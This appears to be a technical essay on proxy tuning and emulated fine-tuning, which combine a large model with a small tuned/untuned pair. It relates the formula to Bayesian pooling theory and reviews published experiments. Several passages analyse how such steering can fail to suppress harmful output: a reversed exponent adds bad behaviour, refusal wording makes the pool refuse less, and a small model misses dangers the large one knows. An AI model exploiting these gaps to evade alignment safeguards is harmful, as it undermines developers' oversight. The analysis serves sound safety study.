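Liu and colleagues also trained a pair of models, one on positive film reviews and the other on negative ones. The large model alone continued neutral prompts positively half the time. Adding the pair raised this to 94%. Reversing the sign of the exponent cut it to 4%, so the same method can add bad behaviour as well as good.

Dividing by a toxic model contrasts two kinds of text. Proxy tuning instead divides by the small model's untuned version, which gives a formula already derived in pooling theory.

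### S as the shared prior

In pooling terms, L × T / S is a multiplicative pool of L and T with 1/S as the calibrating factor. When two opinions share a starting opinion p, multiplying them counts p twice, and a factor of 1/p corrects this. The rule therefore treats S as the starting opinion for both L and T.

Dietrich (2010), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, derives the formula from Bayes' rule. Let E₁ be what one member of a group learned privately and E₂ what the other learned. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would believe

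P(x | E₁, E₂) ∝ p(x) · P(E₁ | x) · P(E₂ | x),

provided that E₁ and E₂ are independent given x. This means that someone who already knew the true outcome could not use one piece of evidence to predict the other. The members don't have to disclose their evidence. Bayes' rule makes the first member's opinion P₁(x) proportional to p(x) · P(E₁ | x), so P(E₁ | x) is proportional to P₁(x)/p(x), and the same holds for the second member. Substituting both gives P₁(x) · P₂(x) / p(x).

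Proxy tuning is thus the correct Bayesian answer if L and T both start from S and the information each adds is independent given the outcome. T starts from S because developers make it by tuning S, but L is trained separately, so describing L as "S plus more information" is at best an approximation.

A more general theorem in the same paper makes this less of a problem. If the members started from different opinions p₁ and p₂, the group's opinion is

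P(x) ∝ p(x) · (P₁(x)/p₁(x)) · (P₂(x)/p₂(x)),

where p is a starting opinion for the group as a whole. Suppose the group adopts L's starting opinion, whatever that was. It then cancels, and L × T / S remains. On this reading S only has to be T's true starting point, and L could even come from a different family of models.

Independence is still necessary, and so is a condition that Dietrich calls "accepting people's likelihood assessments", which requires the group to adopt each member's interpretation of that member's evidence. He defends this for human groups because the other members have not seen the evidence and might not understand a description of it. In proxy tuning, the condition means that the pool has to use the small model's interpretation of the tuning data. The defence is weaker here, because a developer with enough money could tune L on the same data, and a larger model might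 learn more from it.

### Three voters or two

Which axioms the rule satisfies depends on whether S counts as a member of the group. Suppose it does. The three weights are then 1, 1 and −1, which add up to one. (They still do if a developer raises the ratio T/S to some other power.) If all three models agree on a distribution P, the pool is P × P / P, which is P again, so the rule preserves unanimity. If all three update on the same evidence ℓ, the pool becomes

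(Lℓ)(Tℓ) / (Sℓ) = (LT/S) · ℓ,

so the rule is also externally Bayesian. Dietrich and List state their theorem on geometric pools for weights that are not negative, but their proof uses only the fact that the weights total one. It does require every model to give every token some probability. A list of banned tokens that sets all three probabilities to zero would leave 0 × 0 / 0, so an engineer should apply the list to L or to the finished pool.

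If only L and T are members and S stays fixed, evidence that reaches just one of them multiplies the pool by ℓ once, so the rule is individualwise Bayesian. It no longer preserves unanimity, because if L and T both equal P, the pool is P²/S. Losing unanimity is reasonable when the evidence is private. If S gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, and independent pieces of evidence have raised it to 0.6 in both L and T, the pool gives it 0.77.

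Proxy tuning can be both externally and individualwise Bayesian because its inputs include S as well as the members' current opinions. Dietrich's proof that no pooling rule can have both properties covers only rules that take the members' current opinions as their sole input. Evidence that everyone learns becomes part of the shared background and changes S, while evidence that only one member learns leaves S unchanged. *Bayesian Group Belief* treats such prior opinions as separate inputs. There, Dietrich proves that a pool of this form handles public evidence correctly exactly when it makes no difference whether one member or everyone receives the evidence.

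For an engineer who wants to add a politeness score ℓ to a decoder, the consequences are as follows.

| Distributions multiplied by ℓ | Effect on the pool |
|---|---|
| L only, or T only | ℓ |
| L, T and S | ℓ |
| L and T | ℓ² |
| T and S | none |
| S only | 1/ℓ |

The same table applies to an extra instruction in the prompt, to the extent that the instruction changes each model's probabilities by the same factor. If T and S receive the instruction and L does not, the instruction has no effect.

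S makes more sense as a prior than as a voter. Dietrich and List remark that a pooled probability should not normally fall when a member's probability for the same event rises, and S breaks this requirement on every token if it is treated as a voter. A higher prior, however, should lower the pooled probability. Dietrich explains that if the final opinions stay the same, a higher starting probability means that the evidence did less to support the outcome.

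### Rare terms and rare dangers

Dividing by S solves the problem of the rare technical term. L gave the correct term 0.9 and the wrong word 0.1, while T gave the correct term only 0.001. If S, the small model before tuning, also gave the term 0.001, the ratio T/S is 1 for both words and the term keeps its 0.9 from L. The equally weighted geometric pool of L and T cut it to 0.09.

The cancellation works only if the two tiny probabilities match. Tuning changes many of a model's weights at once and can alter some probabilities unintentionally. If T's probability for the correct term falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, the ratio drops to 0.1 and the pool gives the term a probability of about 0.47, so greedy decoding picks the wrong word. A change of less than 0.001 in T's probability has removed almost half of L's. Tuning does little to prevent this because the term hardly ever occurs in the tuning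 data.

Errors in the other direction can make meaningless tokens much more likely. Suppose L gives such a token probability 0.001, and tuning happens to raise the small model's probability for it from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The ratio is 100, and if the other ratios are near 1, the pool gives the token about 0.09. DExperts prevents this by first restricting L's distribution to a shortlist of likely tokens. The small models can reorder this shortlist but can't add to it.

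Dividing by S keeps the small model's ignorance from suppressing useful terms, but it also keeps that ignorance from suppressing dangerous ones. Suppose L assigns 0.9 to a dangerous technical detail instead of a useful term. The small model could never produce the detail, so tuning had nothing to suppress, T and S both assign it 0.001, and the pool keeps L's 0.9. The geometric pool would have reduced it to 0.09, but only because the small model lacked the knowledge, not because tuning had made the detail less likely. Often this will not matter, because an aligned model refuses in its first few words, so the ratio will favour a refusal before the detail comes up. It matters for harmful requests that T does not refuse.

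Even when T recognises them, the wording of its refusals can cause trouble. Suppose tuning has taught the small model one standard refusal that L almost never uses.

| | Harmful answer | Refusal in other words | Standard refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.001 |
| S | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| T | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| L × T / S, renormalised | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

L and S each refuse half the time and T refuses 90% of the time, but the pool refuses only 42% of the time, less often than any of the three. Tuning made one refusal more likely, but cut the other refusals to a ninth of their former probability and the harmful answer to a fifth. L hardly ever gives the refusal that became more likely, so the ratio of T's probability to S's, averaged over L's answers, is only 0.17. The harmful answer's ratio is 0.2, which is above that average, so the pool gives the harmful answer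 more often than L does.

This follows from giving up eventwise independence. If tuning had raised both kinds of refusal in the same proportion, the pool would refuse 90% of the time, as T does. Developers can reduce the risk by choosing an S whose phrasing is similar to L's, or by tuning on refusals with varied wording.

### Experiments with Llama 2

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, tested the rule on Meta's Llama 2 models, which are now long out of date. S was the base model with 7 billion parameters, T was its chat version, and L was the base model with 13 or 70 billion. Meta had also released chat versions of the larger models, so the researchers could compare the pool with a large model that had gone through tuning itself. They used greedy decoding and gave the ratio T/S its plain weight of one. The results with the 70-billion model, in per cent,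 were:

| Test | T alone | L alone | Pool | Large model tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions: win rate | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Arithmetic word problems: correct | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Hateful prompts: toxic replies | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice: correct | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Misleading questions, written answers: true and informative | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

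Liu and colleagues report that the pool closed 88% of the gap between the base model and the directly tuned one, averaged over the five tests. This is weaker evidence for combining models than it seems, because the small chat model alone closes about 76% of the gap by the same kind of calculation. It closes that much because the base model scores so badly on tests that require it to follow instructions.

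A stricter measure is the share of the directly tuned model's lead over T that the pool keeps. It keeps about 70% on open-ended instructions, but only 31% on arithmetic and 27% on the multiple-choice questions. On these tests, the pool kept all of the small model's good behaviour on toxicity but only part of the large model's skill.

The condition about likelihood assessments may explain the arithmetic score. Tuning taught the small model to set out its reasoning as well as a model of that size can, and the pool used what the small model had learned. The large chat model, by contrast, learned from tuning with its own greater ability. Liu and colleagues' analysis of single tokens supports this explanation. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they measured how much the rule raised the probability of each token it chose. The average rise was 0.131 to the left of an equals sign, where the model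 sets up a calculation, and 0.056 to the right, where it only states the result. The small model therefore had the most influence on the choice of reasoning steps, where its limitations probably do the most harm.

On the misleading questions, the rule gave its biggest boosts to words in phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth". Liu and colleagues take both findings as signs that instruction tuning mainly changes reasoning and style and adds little knowledge. If so, T/S should be near 1 on most factual words, as the cure for ignorance requires. The written answers are consistent with this view. The pool's answers were truthful 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned model, and were informative almost as often. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning can damage what a model knows, while proxy tuning leaves the large model unchanged.

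Tuning the small model for a single task gave mixed results. A small model tuned on trivia questions answered 55.8% correctly on its own. Pooling it with the 70-billion-parameter model raised the score to 62.7%, close to the 63.1% of a large model tuned on the same questions, but pooling it with the 13-billion-parameter model gave only 55.9%. On arithmetic, the tuned small model scored 40.6%, the pool with the 70-billion-parameter model 53.9%, and the directly tuned large model 67.9%.

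The arithmetic training data put four hash marks before every final answer, a format that an untuned model would almost never produce. More than 99.7% of the pool's answers followed it. The pool can therefore produce a token that has low probability in L if T/S is large enough. This helps when the small model has learned a useful new format, but it hurts when the large ratio is noise. Limiting the pool to a shortlist of L's likely tokens would tend to block both the new format and the noise.

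One small experiment came close to the textbook case of private information. The training data for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reportedly ended in September 2021, so Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model further on articles about later events, then used the rule to answer multiple-choice questions about recent news. S scored 28.4%, T 37.2%, GPT-3.5 alone 54.2% and the pool 56.5%. The gain is modest, and the researchers made the task easier by searching for articles relevant to each question. Still, a much weaker model improved a stronger one, because the rule used only what the weaker model had learned from the further training.

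### Code, and counting the same lesson twice

On programming tasks, the pool often did worse than the small tuned model T alone. T was a version of the 7-billion-parameter model that had extensive further training on code, with mostly Python in the final stage. S was again the plain base model. The scores are the percentage of problems solved within ten attempts.

| | Writing Python functions | Data science problems |
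|---|---|---|
| T alone | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| 13-billion base model | 33.7 | 26.2 |
| 13-billion pool | 65.7 | 42.8 |
| 13-billion model tuned directly | 78.6 | 56.9 |
| 70-billion base model | 62.0 | 43.9 |
| 70-billion pool | 70.7 | 50.6 |
| 70-billion model tuned directly | 89.2 | 67.6 |

To explain this, Liu and colleagues regroup the formula as T × (L/S), which applies the benefit of greater size to the small tuned model. They suggest that more general pretraining doesn't help a model that has already specialised in a field. That would explain why the pool gained nothing over T, but not why the 13-billion pool scored nearly 11 points below T on the data science problems.

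Double counting is another possible reason. L learned more about code from the web than S did, and T learned much of the same material in its extra training. The ratios L/S and T/S then both reflect this material, so multiplying them counts it twice.

This can make the pool worse than T. Suppose a software library has renamed a function, and most code on the web still uses the old name. S gives the two names equal probability. L and T have both learned from web code that the old name is three times as likely. T was also trained on specialist material that favours the new name by five to one. T's odds for the new name are therefore five to three, a probability of 0.63, and L's are one to three, a probability of 0.25. The pool multiplies these odds and gets five to nine, a probability of 0.36. It counts the web code twice, so it favours the old name even though T alone favours the new one.

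Dietrich's treatment of overlapping information explains the error. In a group of two, the pool should divide by the opinion based on everything both members know. S is the wrong divisor because it lacks something that both of the others have learned. The right divisor gives the new name 0.25, which is what the web code alone supports, and dividing by it brings the pool back to 0.63. In larger groups, where some members share information that others lack, the correction requires a separate opinion for each overlapping subgroup and a step-by-step procedure for combining them.

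The published scores don't show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true. Double counting fits the pattern across tasks, since L had presumably seen a lot of code but little that resembled chat tuning and no news from after its training. The scoring method may also have contributed, because counting evidence twice makes the distribution too sharp. Ten attempts at a problem will then tend to resemble one another, which lowers the chance that at least one succeeds.

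One remedy is to train the small model inside the combination. In ordinary proxy tuning, developers tune T alone and then combine it with L and S. *CPT* (2024), short for Consistent Proxy Tuning, instead keeps L and S frozen and adjusts T so that the three-model combination fits the training data. Where L already makes the right token likely, training does little to move T away from S. The ratio T/S should therefore hold mainly what L lacks, as the independence condition requires.

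*Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025), which uses the same approach, stresses that the difference between L and S should have about the same weight in training as in use. It also warns that if the weight is too large, the small model may depend on L's outputs, learn less from the training data and absorb L's errors.

### Reasoning models and mixed families

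In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) apply the rule to long reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length, checks its steps and corrects itself. They call the method ThinkLogit. L was Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that does not reason in this way. T was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had been trained to do so on 800,000 examples written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and S was the same small model before that training.

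L averaged 32.3% over five sets of mathematics and science problems, T 32.5%, and the pool 40.2%. A 32-billion-parameter model that had itself learned from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 57.2%, so the pool closed about a third of the gap between L and that model. The pool beat both members on all five sets. On graduate-level science questions, for example, T scored 28.9%, L 36.9% and the pool 41.8%. T apparently contributed the habit of checking, and L most of the scientific knowledge.

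The method needed a warm-up in which L wrote the first 100 tokens alone. When Zhang and colleagues applied the ratio from the first token onward, the pool produced repetitive text and had the lowest accuracy of any setting they tried. A possible cause is that errors in the ratio build up, since each badly chosen token becomes part of the text from which all three models predict the next one.

They also found that a better small model does not always make a better pool. On a set of 40 competition problems, the basic pool scored 62.2%. Further training on the small model's own correct answers made that model stronger by itself but lowered the pool's score to 55.6%. Training it to prefer correct answers from either model to wrong answers from the other raised the pool's score to 63.7%. With so few problems, a difference of a point or two means little, but the drop of nearly seven points supports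 the case for training T specifically for use in the pool. The small model trained on these preferences also improved a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family, so its usefulness was not limited to one L.

Adding logits normally requires the models to divide text into the same tokens, which models from different developers seldom do. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, avoid this requirement by pooling bytes, the small units in which computers store text. For each model, their program finds the token sequences that could cover the text so far, groups them by the next byte and adds up the probabilities in each group. Every model then has a distribution over the same 256 bytes, so the rule applies as before.

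They used it to steer Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with a pair of 1-billion-parameter models from another developer's OLMo 2 family.

| Test | L alone | T alone | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions: win rate | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Arithmetic word problems: correct | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| General knowledge, with written reasoning: correct | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The pool scored more than 20 points above the better of the two models on both arithmetic and general knowledge. Some of that gain probably reflects the test format. The general knowledge test required written reasoning and gave no examples to imitate, so an untuned model could fail questions whose answers it had learned. On open-ended instructions, adding the larger model did not improve T's score.

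These results support the more relaxed version of the Bayesian condition. The ratio between T and S was informative for Llama 3.1, even though Llama 3.1 comes from another family and, unlike T, did not start from the small OLMo model.

Pooling over bytes can give different results from pooling over tokens, even when all the models share a vocabulary. Many tokens begin with the same byte, so moving from tokens to bytes merges outcomes before pooling. L × T / S lacks the marginalisation property, which means that merging outcomes before pooling can give a different result from merging them afterwards.

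## Emulated fine-tuning: separating knowledge from values

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) derives the same formula, L × T / S, from a theory of tuning and calls the method emulated fine-tuning. In this account, L contributes the knowledge from its general training, and T / S contributes the behaviour that tuning instilled. The result should approximate what developers would get by tuning L itself.

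One of the paper's examples is the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small base model gives high probability to his year of birth and to two different cities. After tuning, the small model answers with a place, but it can't reliably pick the right city. The large base model has learned the facts but may give the year instead. Multiplying L by T/S suppresses the year, and L's knowledge then determines which city is chosen.

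### Tuning as reward maximisation

Suppose a developer can give every answer x a reward r(x), a number that is higher for better answers. Training for reward alone would push the model towards its single highest-scoring answer, so the developer also penalises movement away from the base model. Tuning S then means looking for the distribution P that maximises

J(P) = (average of r(x) under P) − β · D(P‖S),

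where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty.

To find the best P, define

P\*(x) = S(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives r(x) = β log(P\*(x)/S(x)) + β log Z. After substituting that into J, the terms in S cancel and leave

J(P) = β log Z − β · D(P‖P\*).

The divergence is zero when P equals P\* and positive otherwise, so P\* is the optimum.

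If tuning reaches this optimum, T is P\*, and the reward is β log(T(x)/S(x)) plus a constant. This log ratio is the implicit reward, which anyone with access to T and S can compute without knowing the developer's reward. Tuning L with the same reward and β would give L(x) · exp(r(x)/β), renormalised. Since exp(r(x)/β) is proportional to T(x)/S(x), the result is L × T / S.

With β set to 1, the implicit rewards in the running example are 0.41 for A (skilled and acceptable), −2.71 for B (skilled and harmful) and 0.31 for C (clumsy and harmless). Tuning barely changed the relative probability of A and C, so the pool keeps L's strong preference for A over C. Tuning also lowered B by about three points relative to A and C, and the pool applies that reduction to L.

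The optimum is also a Bayesian posterior, with exp(r/β) as the likelihood. T is S updated on the evidence from tuning, and the pool is L updated on the same evidence.

The pool equals a directly tuned L only under three conditions. Direct tuning must use the same reward and β as the small model's tuning. The small model's implicit reward must be right even for answers that only L would write. The formula must also apply to whole texts, whereas Mitchell and colleagues apply it token by token as an approximation.

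### Swapping the sizes

Mitchell and colleagues used the formula to separate what a model gains in pretraining (its initial training on general text) from what it gains in tuning. They tested both up-scaling, which combines a large base model with a small model's tuning ratio, and down-scaling, which combines a small base model with a large model's tuning ratio. The models came from the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, which are now long out of date. The small models had 7 billion parameters and the large base models had 65 to 180 billion.

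Each combination answered 256 everyday chatbot requests and 256 questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer and measured its helpfulness by estimating the probability that a very critical user would be completely satisfied with it.

Larger pretraining mostly improved factuality, and larger tuning mostly improved helpfulness. On a scale where the small tuned model scores 0 and the large tuned model scores 1, up-scaling reached nearly 0.7 for factuality, averaged over model families and prompt sets. The large base model changed the small tuned model's distribution at only a few tokens. In an answer about the calories in cauliflower, one of the big changes was at the number, where knowledge should matter.

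These results support the separation but count against exact transfer. If tuning had changed the large and small models by the same ratio at every token, up-scaling would have reproduced the large tuned model and scored 1 on both measures. Down-scaling would have reproduced the small tuned model and scored 0. Instead, up-scaling scored below 1 on factuality, and a large model's ratio made a small base model more helpful than the small model's own ratio did. The large model therefore learned something from tuning that the small model did not.

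The factuality scores depend on GPT-4, which is an imperfect judge. Mitchell and colleagues also had human workers check 100 answers, and the workers agreed with GPT-4 only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any factual error. GPT-4 found errors in about half of the answers, so random guessing would have agreed with it about half the time. The researchers then examined 30 of the disagreements themselves and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. If GPT-4 and the workers were right whenever they agreed, GPT-4's accuracy would be about 91% and the workers' about 70%. This check covered factual errors but not helpfulness, and satisfying a critical user takes skill as well as good values.

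Another experiment came closer to testing values. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one copy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then averaged the two implicit rewards with weights λ and 1 − λ. In pooling terms, they replaced T with a geometric pool of the two tuned models:

P(x) ∝ L(x) · T_help(x)^λ · T_safe(x)^(1−λ) / S(x).

Changing λ moved the answers smoothly between helpful and harmless without further training. Replacing the small base model with the 70-billion-parameter one allowed more helpful answers at the same rate of harm. GPT-4 again judged helpfulness and harmlessness. The experiment shows that a developer can adjust values through the ratio, though the ratio may also contain something other than values.

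### What else the ratio contains

Mitchell and colleagues point out that the method applies to any tuned model, because any T can be written as S × (T/S). For the same reason, the decomposition can't show what the model learned from tuning. If a developer trains a small model on railway timetables, the log ratio is an implicit reward for the departure times listed in them, even if those times are out of date.

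The pool can also be written as

S × (L/S) × (T/S).

The ratio L/S compares a large model with a small one, and T/S compares a tuned model with an untuned one. The formula treats both ratios identically, so calling L/S "knowledge" and T/S "values" is a claim about how developers trained the models. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) similarly interprets the ratio used in contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that have a higher probability under one model than under another. It shows that the log of this ratio is an implicit reward, up to a scale factor.

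Experiments confirm that T/S can carry knowledge and skill. In the news experiment with proxy tuning, the ratio carried facts about recent events. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on transferring long reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter L alone scored 14.6% on a set of competition problems. Adding the ratio from a 1.5-billion-parameter pair raised this to 22.5%, and the ratio from a 7-billion-parameter pair raised it to 35.8%. If the ratio carried only a preference for checking one's work, the gain should not depend so heavily on the size of the model that learned it. However, the comparison leaves out the 7-billion-parameter model's own score, so much of the pool's success may come from T.

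Developers need to treat skill and values differently, but the ratio of the small model's probabilities after and before tuning doesn't distinguish them. In the running example, tuning cut the small model's probability for B from 0.30 to 0.02, a ratio of about 0.07. If the tuning taught that B is harmful, L needs the same correction. But if it taught that B is false, and L has good evidence that B is true, the correction makes L worse.

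### Whether a large model would learn the same reward

Two models tuned with the same reward and penalty should end up with the same ratio, but only if both reach the optimum. A small model can learn only the parts of the reward that it can detect. If the reward penalises subtle errors in an argument, for example, a small model may learn only to avoid the phrases that often accompany those errors.

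The theory also fits reward-based tuning better than imitation, in which a model learns to copy example answers. Suppose 90% of the examples open politely, while S does so 10% of the time and L 50%. Successful imitation takes either model to 90%. The ratio T/S is then 9 for polite openings and 0.11 for the rest, and applying it to L gives 99% polite openings. The pool overshoots because the ratio contains the correction S needed, which is larger than the one L needed. In two of Mitchell and colleagues' three model families, the tuned models had learned by imitating conversations between people and chatbots.

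Still, tuning seems to push different models in broadly similar directions. *Cross-model Control* (2024) reports that tuning changes the logits of different models in "remarkably similar" ways, and trains one tiny model to supply the change for several larger ones. *RAST* (2025) compared models of different sizes that had learned mathematical reasoning by reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. Transfer recovered more of the benefit of training when the changes in the two models pointed in more similar directions.

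This similarity is an average over many tokens and doesn't measure how large the changes are. Two models could score high on it and still differ at the few tokens that determine whether an answer is harmful. Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They applied a ratio from small Qwen models to large models from three other developers, and all three improved on a set of 500 mathematics problems, one by 25.9 percentage points.

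### Answers that only the large model would write

A small model can sometimes judge an answer that it could not have written. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a puzzle about Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The training data paired correct routes with incorrect ones. On new networks, the model's implicit reward ranked the correct route higher 99.3% of the time, but the model could not produce any correct routes itself.

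This is possible because the reward depends on how much tuning changed a probability. Suppose S gives a correct answer a probability of one in a billion and tuning makes it ten times as likely. T will still almost never write that answer. But if L gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3 and wrong answers 0.7, and tuning left the small model's probabilities for the wrong answers unchanged, the pool gives the correct answer 0.81.

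However, the small model had to be trained on correct routes that it could not have found itself. When developers tune a small model by rewarding its own answers, answers that it never writes receive no reward or penalty, so the ratio for those answers depends on side effects of the training.

Unfamiliar wording is a more serious problem. Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer four responses that expressed agreement with a statement to four that expressed disagreement. The implicit reward ranked the original responses perfectly. But when the researchers reworded the responses, it ranked only about 2% of the pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. An explicit reward model, which computes a score from the model's internal representation of the text, ranked all the reworded pairs correctly.

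This happens because token probabilities at each position sum to one, so making "yes" more likely at the start of a response makes other tokens, including "certainly", less likely. Training a model to favor a good answer can therefore lower the reward for a rewording of it. For the same reason, tuning on one standard refusal can make a pool refuse less often, as in the earlier example.

The experiment used only eight training responses, so it probably exaggerates the effect. In more realistic tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, implicit rewards still tended to do worse than explicit ones when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses. Implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed, such as from general chat to mathematics or code. A small model's reward may therefore be more reliable on a subject new to its tuning than on a familiar answer that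 L words in its own way.

Training the small model on L's answers should help. The effect of Zhang and colleagues' preference training on the 40 competition problems depended on which model wrote the answers in each pair. L alone scored 57.2%.

| Training pairs for the small model | Pool's score |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 62.2 |
| Both small model's: correct over incorrect | 58.8 |
| Small model's correct over L's incorrect | 57.2 |
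| L's correct over small model's incorrect | 51.9 |
| An equal number of pairs, mixing the last two kinds | 63.7 |

Only the mixture did no harm. This is probably because, when the better answer always comes from the same model, the small model can learn to recognise which model wrote an answer instead of judging its quality. With the mixture, knowing which model wrote an answer doesn't help. The pairs all came from mathematics, and on programming problems the same training lowered the pool's score from 54.1% to 52.4%.

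Some of the pool's failures also suggest that the small model could not judge what L needed. In one problem about a game, the pool correctly worked out that 21 was a winning position but then listed it as a losing one. The mistake hid a simple pattern, so the pool kept working through the positions one by one until it ran out of space. On a geometry problem, the pool lacked a necessary idea and repeated the same derivation for more than a thousand tokens before guessing. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to the pool being pushed to reason for longer even when L lacks the knowledge to make progress.

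### Small guides for models up to 70 billion parameters

Recent work on "weak-to-strong" guidance, in which a weaker model steers a stronger one, reports high scores. Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMdoctor*, steer a large "patient" model with a small "doctor". In their main experiments the rule was

P(x) ∝ L(x) · Q(x)^0.8,

where Q is the doctor's distribution. There is no division by S. The comparison between two models takes place during training instead. The researchers prompt one model to be helpful and then to be lazy, and find the tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two. Those tokens earn a positive reward in answers that people preferred and a negative one in answers that people rejected.

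The doctor then learns to make its probabilities follow these rewards. If it succeeded completely, Q would contain only reward, and S would have nothing to remove. But the doctor starts out as an ordinary language model, so a low probability may still reflect ignorance.

Shen and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter "doctor" model to steer models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters that had already learned to follow instructions. They compared this with direct preference optimisation, a standard way of tuning a model on pairs of better and worse answers. After a correction for answer length, the steered 70-billion-parameter model won 82.5% of comparisons against a fixed opponent, and the directly tuned model of the same size won 82.0%.

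The doctor was trained on rewards from a 7-billion-parameter model, so its training did transfer to a much larger one. But the larger model was compared with the unsteered 7-billion-parameter model, which had been trained to follow instructions but not tuned on preferences. A 70-billion-parameter model from the same family should often beat it without any steering. The test also used general instructions, most of which a small model can presumably understand, so it provides little evidence about harmful answers that a small model would mistake for harmless ones.

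Shen and colleagues also prove that as the exponent on the guide grows, the combination converges on the guide's most probable tokens. They present this convergence as a weakness of earlier methods, but the proof depends only on the form of the combination rule, which LLMdoctor also uses. In their experiments on a 7-billion-parameter patient model, performance peaked at an exponent of 0.8 and eventually fell as they raised it further.

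Dividing by S changes which answer becomes most likely under strong guidance. In the running example, L × T³ gives the clumsy answer C a probability of 0.70, because C has the highest probability under T. L × (T/S)³ gives the skilled and acceptable answer A a probability of 0.87, because tuning raised A's probability by the largest factor. As the exponent grows, the combined model concentrates on whichever answer tuning raised most, which is useful only if the ratio T/S is reliable.

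*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) uses a small model to score candidate tokens and intervenes at only some steps. It reports that a much smaller scoring model still steers a large one well, often with fewer interventions than one closer in size. This fits Mitchell and colleagues' finding that the combined models differ substantially at only a few tokens.

### Pooling beliefs and values separately

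Economists have studied the idea of taking beliefs and values from different people in its own right. In their standard model, a person gives a probability to each possible state of the world and a utility to each outcome, then chooses the option with the highest average utility. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, ask whether a group can decide in the same way under these conditions:

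- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on the members' values.
- If all members have the same beliefs, the group has them too.
- The group never chooses an option when every member prefers another one (the Pareto condition).

They prove that the group's beliefs must then copy those of one fixed member, a belief dictator.

*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows the difficulty with an example adapted from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler. Two men are deciding whether to fight a duel. Each expects to win, and not fighting has a utility of zero for both.

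| | Utility if the first man wins | Utility if the second man wins | Probability that the first man wins | Expected utility of a duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 1 | −5 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Second man | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Average of both | 0.5 | −2 | 0.50 | −0.75 |
| First man's values, second man's beliefs | 1 | −5 | 0.15 | −4.10 |

Both men want the duel, but averaging their beliefs and values leads the group to reject it, which violates the Pareto condition.

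Taking beliefs from L and values from T can violate the Pareto condition, even though it makes L a belief dictator, as the theorem's exception requires. The theorem shows only that a belief dictator is necessary. In the last row of the table, the second man is a belief dictator, but the group still rejects a duel that both men want.

The violation is reasonable in this case. The men agree only because they disagree about who will win, which Philippe Mongin called "spurious" agreement. A developer may want to override agreement between L and T for the same reason. L might favour a dangerous answer because its training never discouraged harm, and T might favour it because it does not detect the danger, so their agreement is no reason to give the answer.

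Weaker versions of the Pareto condition avoid the impossibility. Gilboa and colleagues apply it only where the members agree on the relevant probabilities, and find that the group must average both beliefs and values linearly. Dietrich applies it only when the members agree on all probabilities, and also requires the group to update by Bayes' rule. The group must then pool values linearly and beliefs geometrically. His rules allow L to have all the weight on beliefs and T to have all the weight on values, so the combination developers want is coherent.

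The impossibility also disappears if the members share either their probabilities or their utilities. Mongin found that, under certain technical assumptions, the strong Pareto condition cannot be met otherwise. For L and T, sharing probabilities would mean that the large model knew no more than the small one, and sharing utilities would mean that L was already aligned. Either way, there would be little reason to combine them.

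### When only the outputs are visible

All these theorems take beliefs and values as separate inputs. In Dietrich's framework, an observer can infer both from a person's preferences among a wide range of bets. A single output distribution doesn't contain enough information to separate them, because it reflects the combined effect of a model's beliefs and values.

Suppose a user asks how to combine two cleaning products. T's tuning in effect assigns a utility of 1 to harmless help, −10 to advice that produces a poisonous gas and 0 to refusing. T assigns a 5% probability to gas, so answering has an expected utility of 0.45, and T answers. L's training data imply a 95% chance of gas. With L's beliefs and T's values, answering has an expected utility of −9.45, so the right decision is to refuse.

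L × T / S does not produce that decision. T answers because it detects no danger, and S would have answered too, so T/S is close to 1 and the pool answers about as often as L does. T has the values that would have led to a refusal, but they never affected its output. Emulated fine-tuning therefore transfers T's behaviour, which already depends on T's beliefs, so Hylland and Zeckhauser's first condition fails.

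T can get the missing belief from the text itself, because all three models condition on everything the pool has written so far. If L's knowledge leads the pool to write that the two products release a poisonous gas, T's next-token probabilities can take account of that, and T/S can start to favour a warning. Developers therefore have a reason to make the pool state the relevant facts before it answers. This helps only if the pool states the dangerous fact and T can interpret it correctly.

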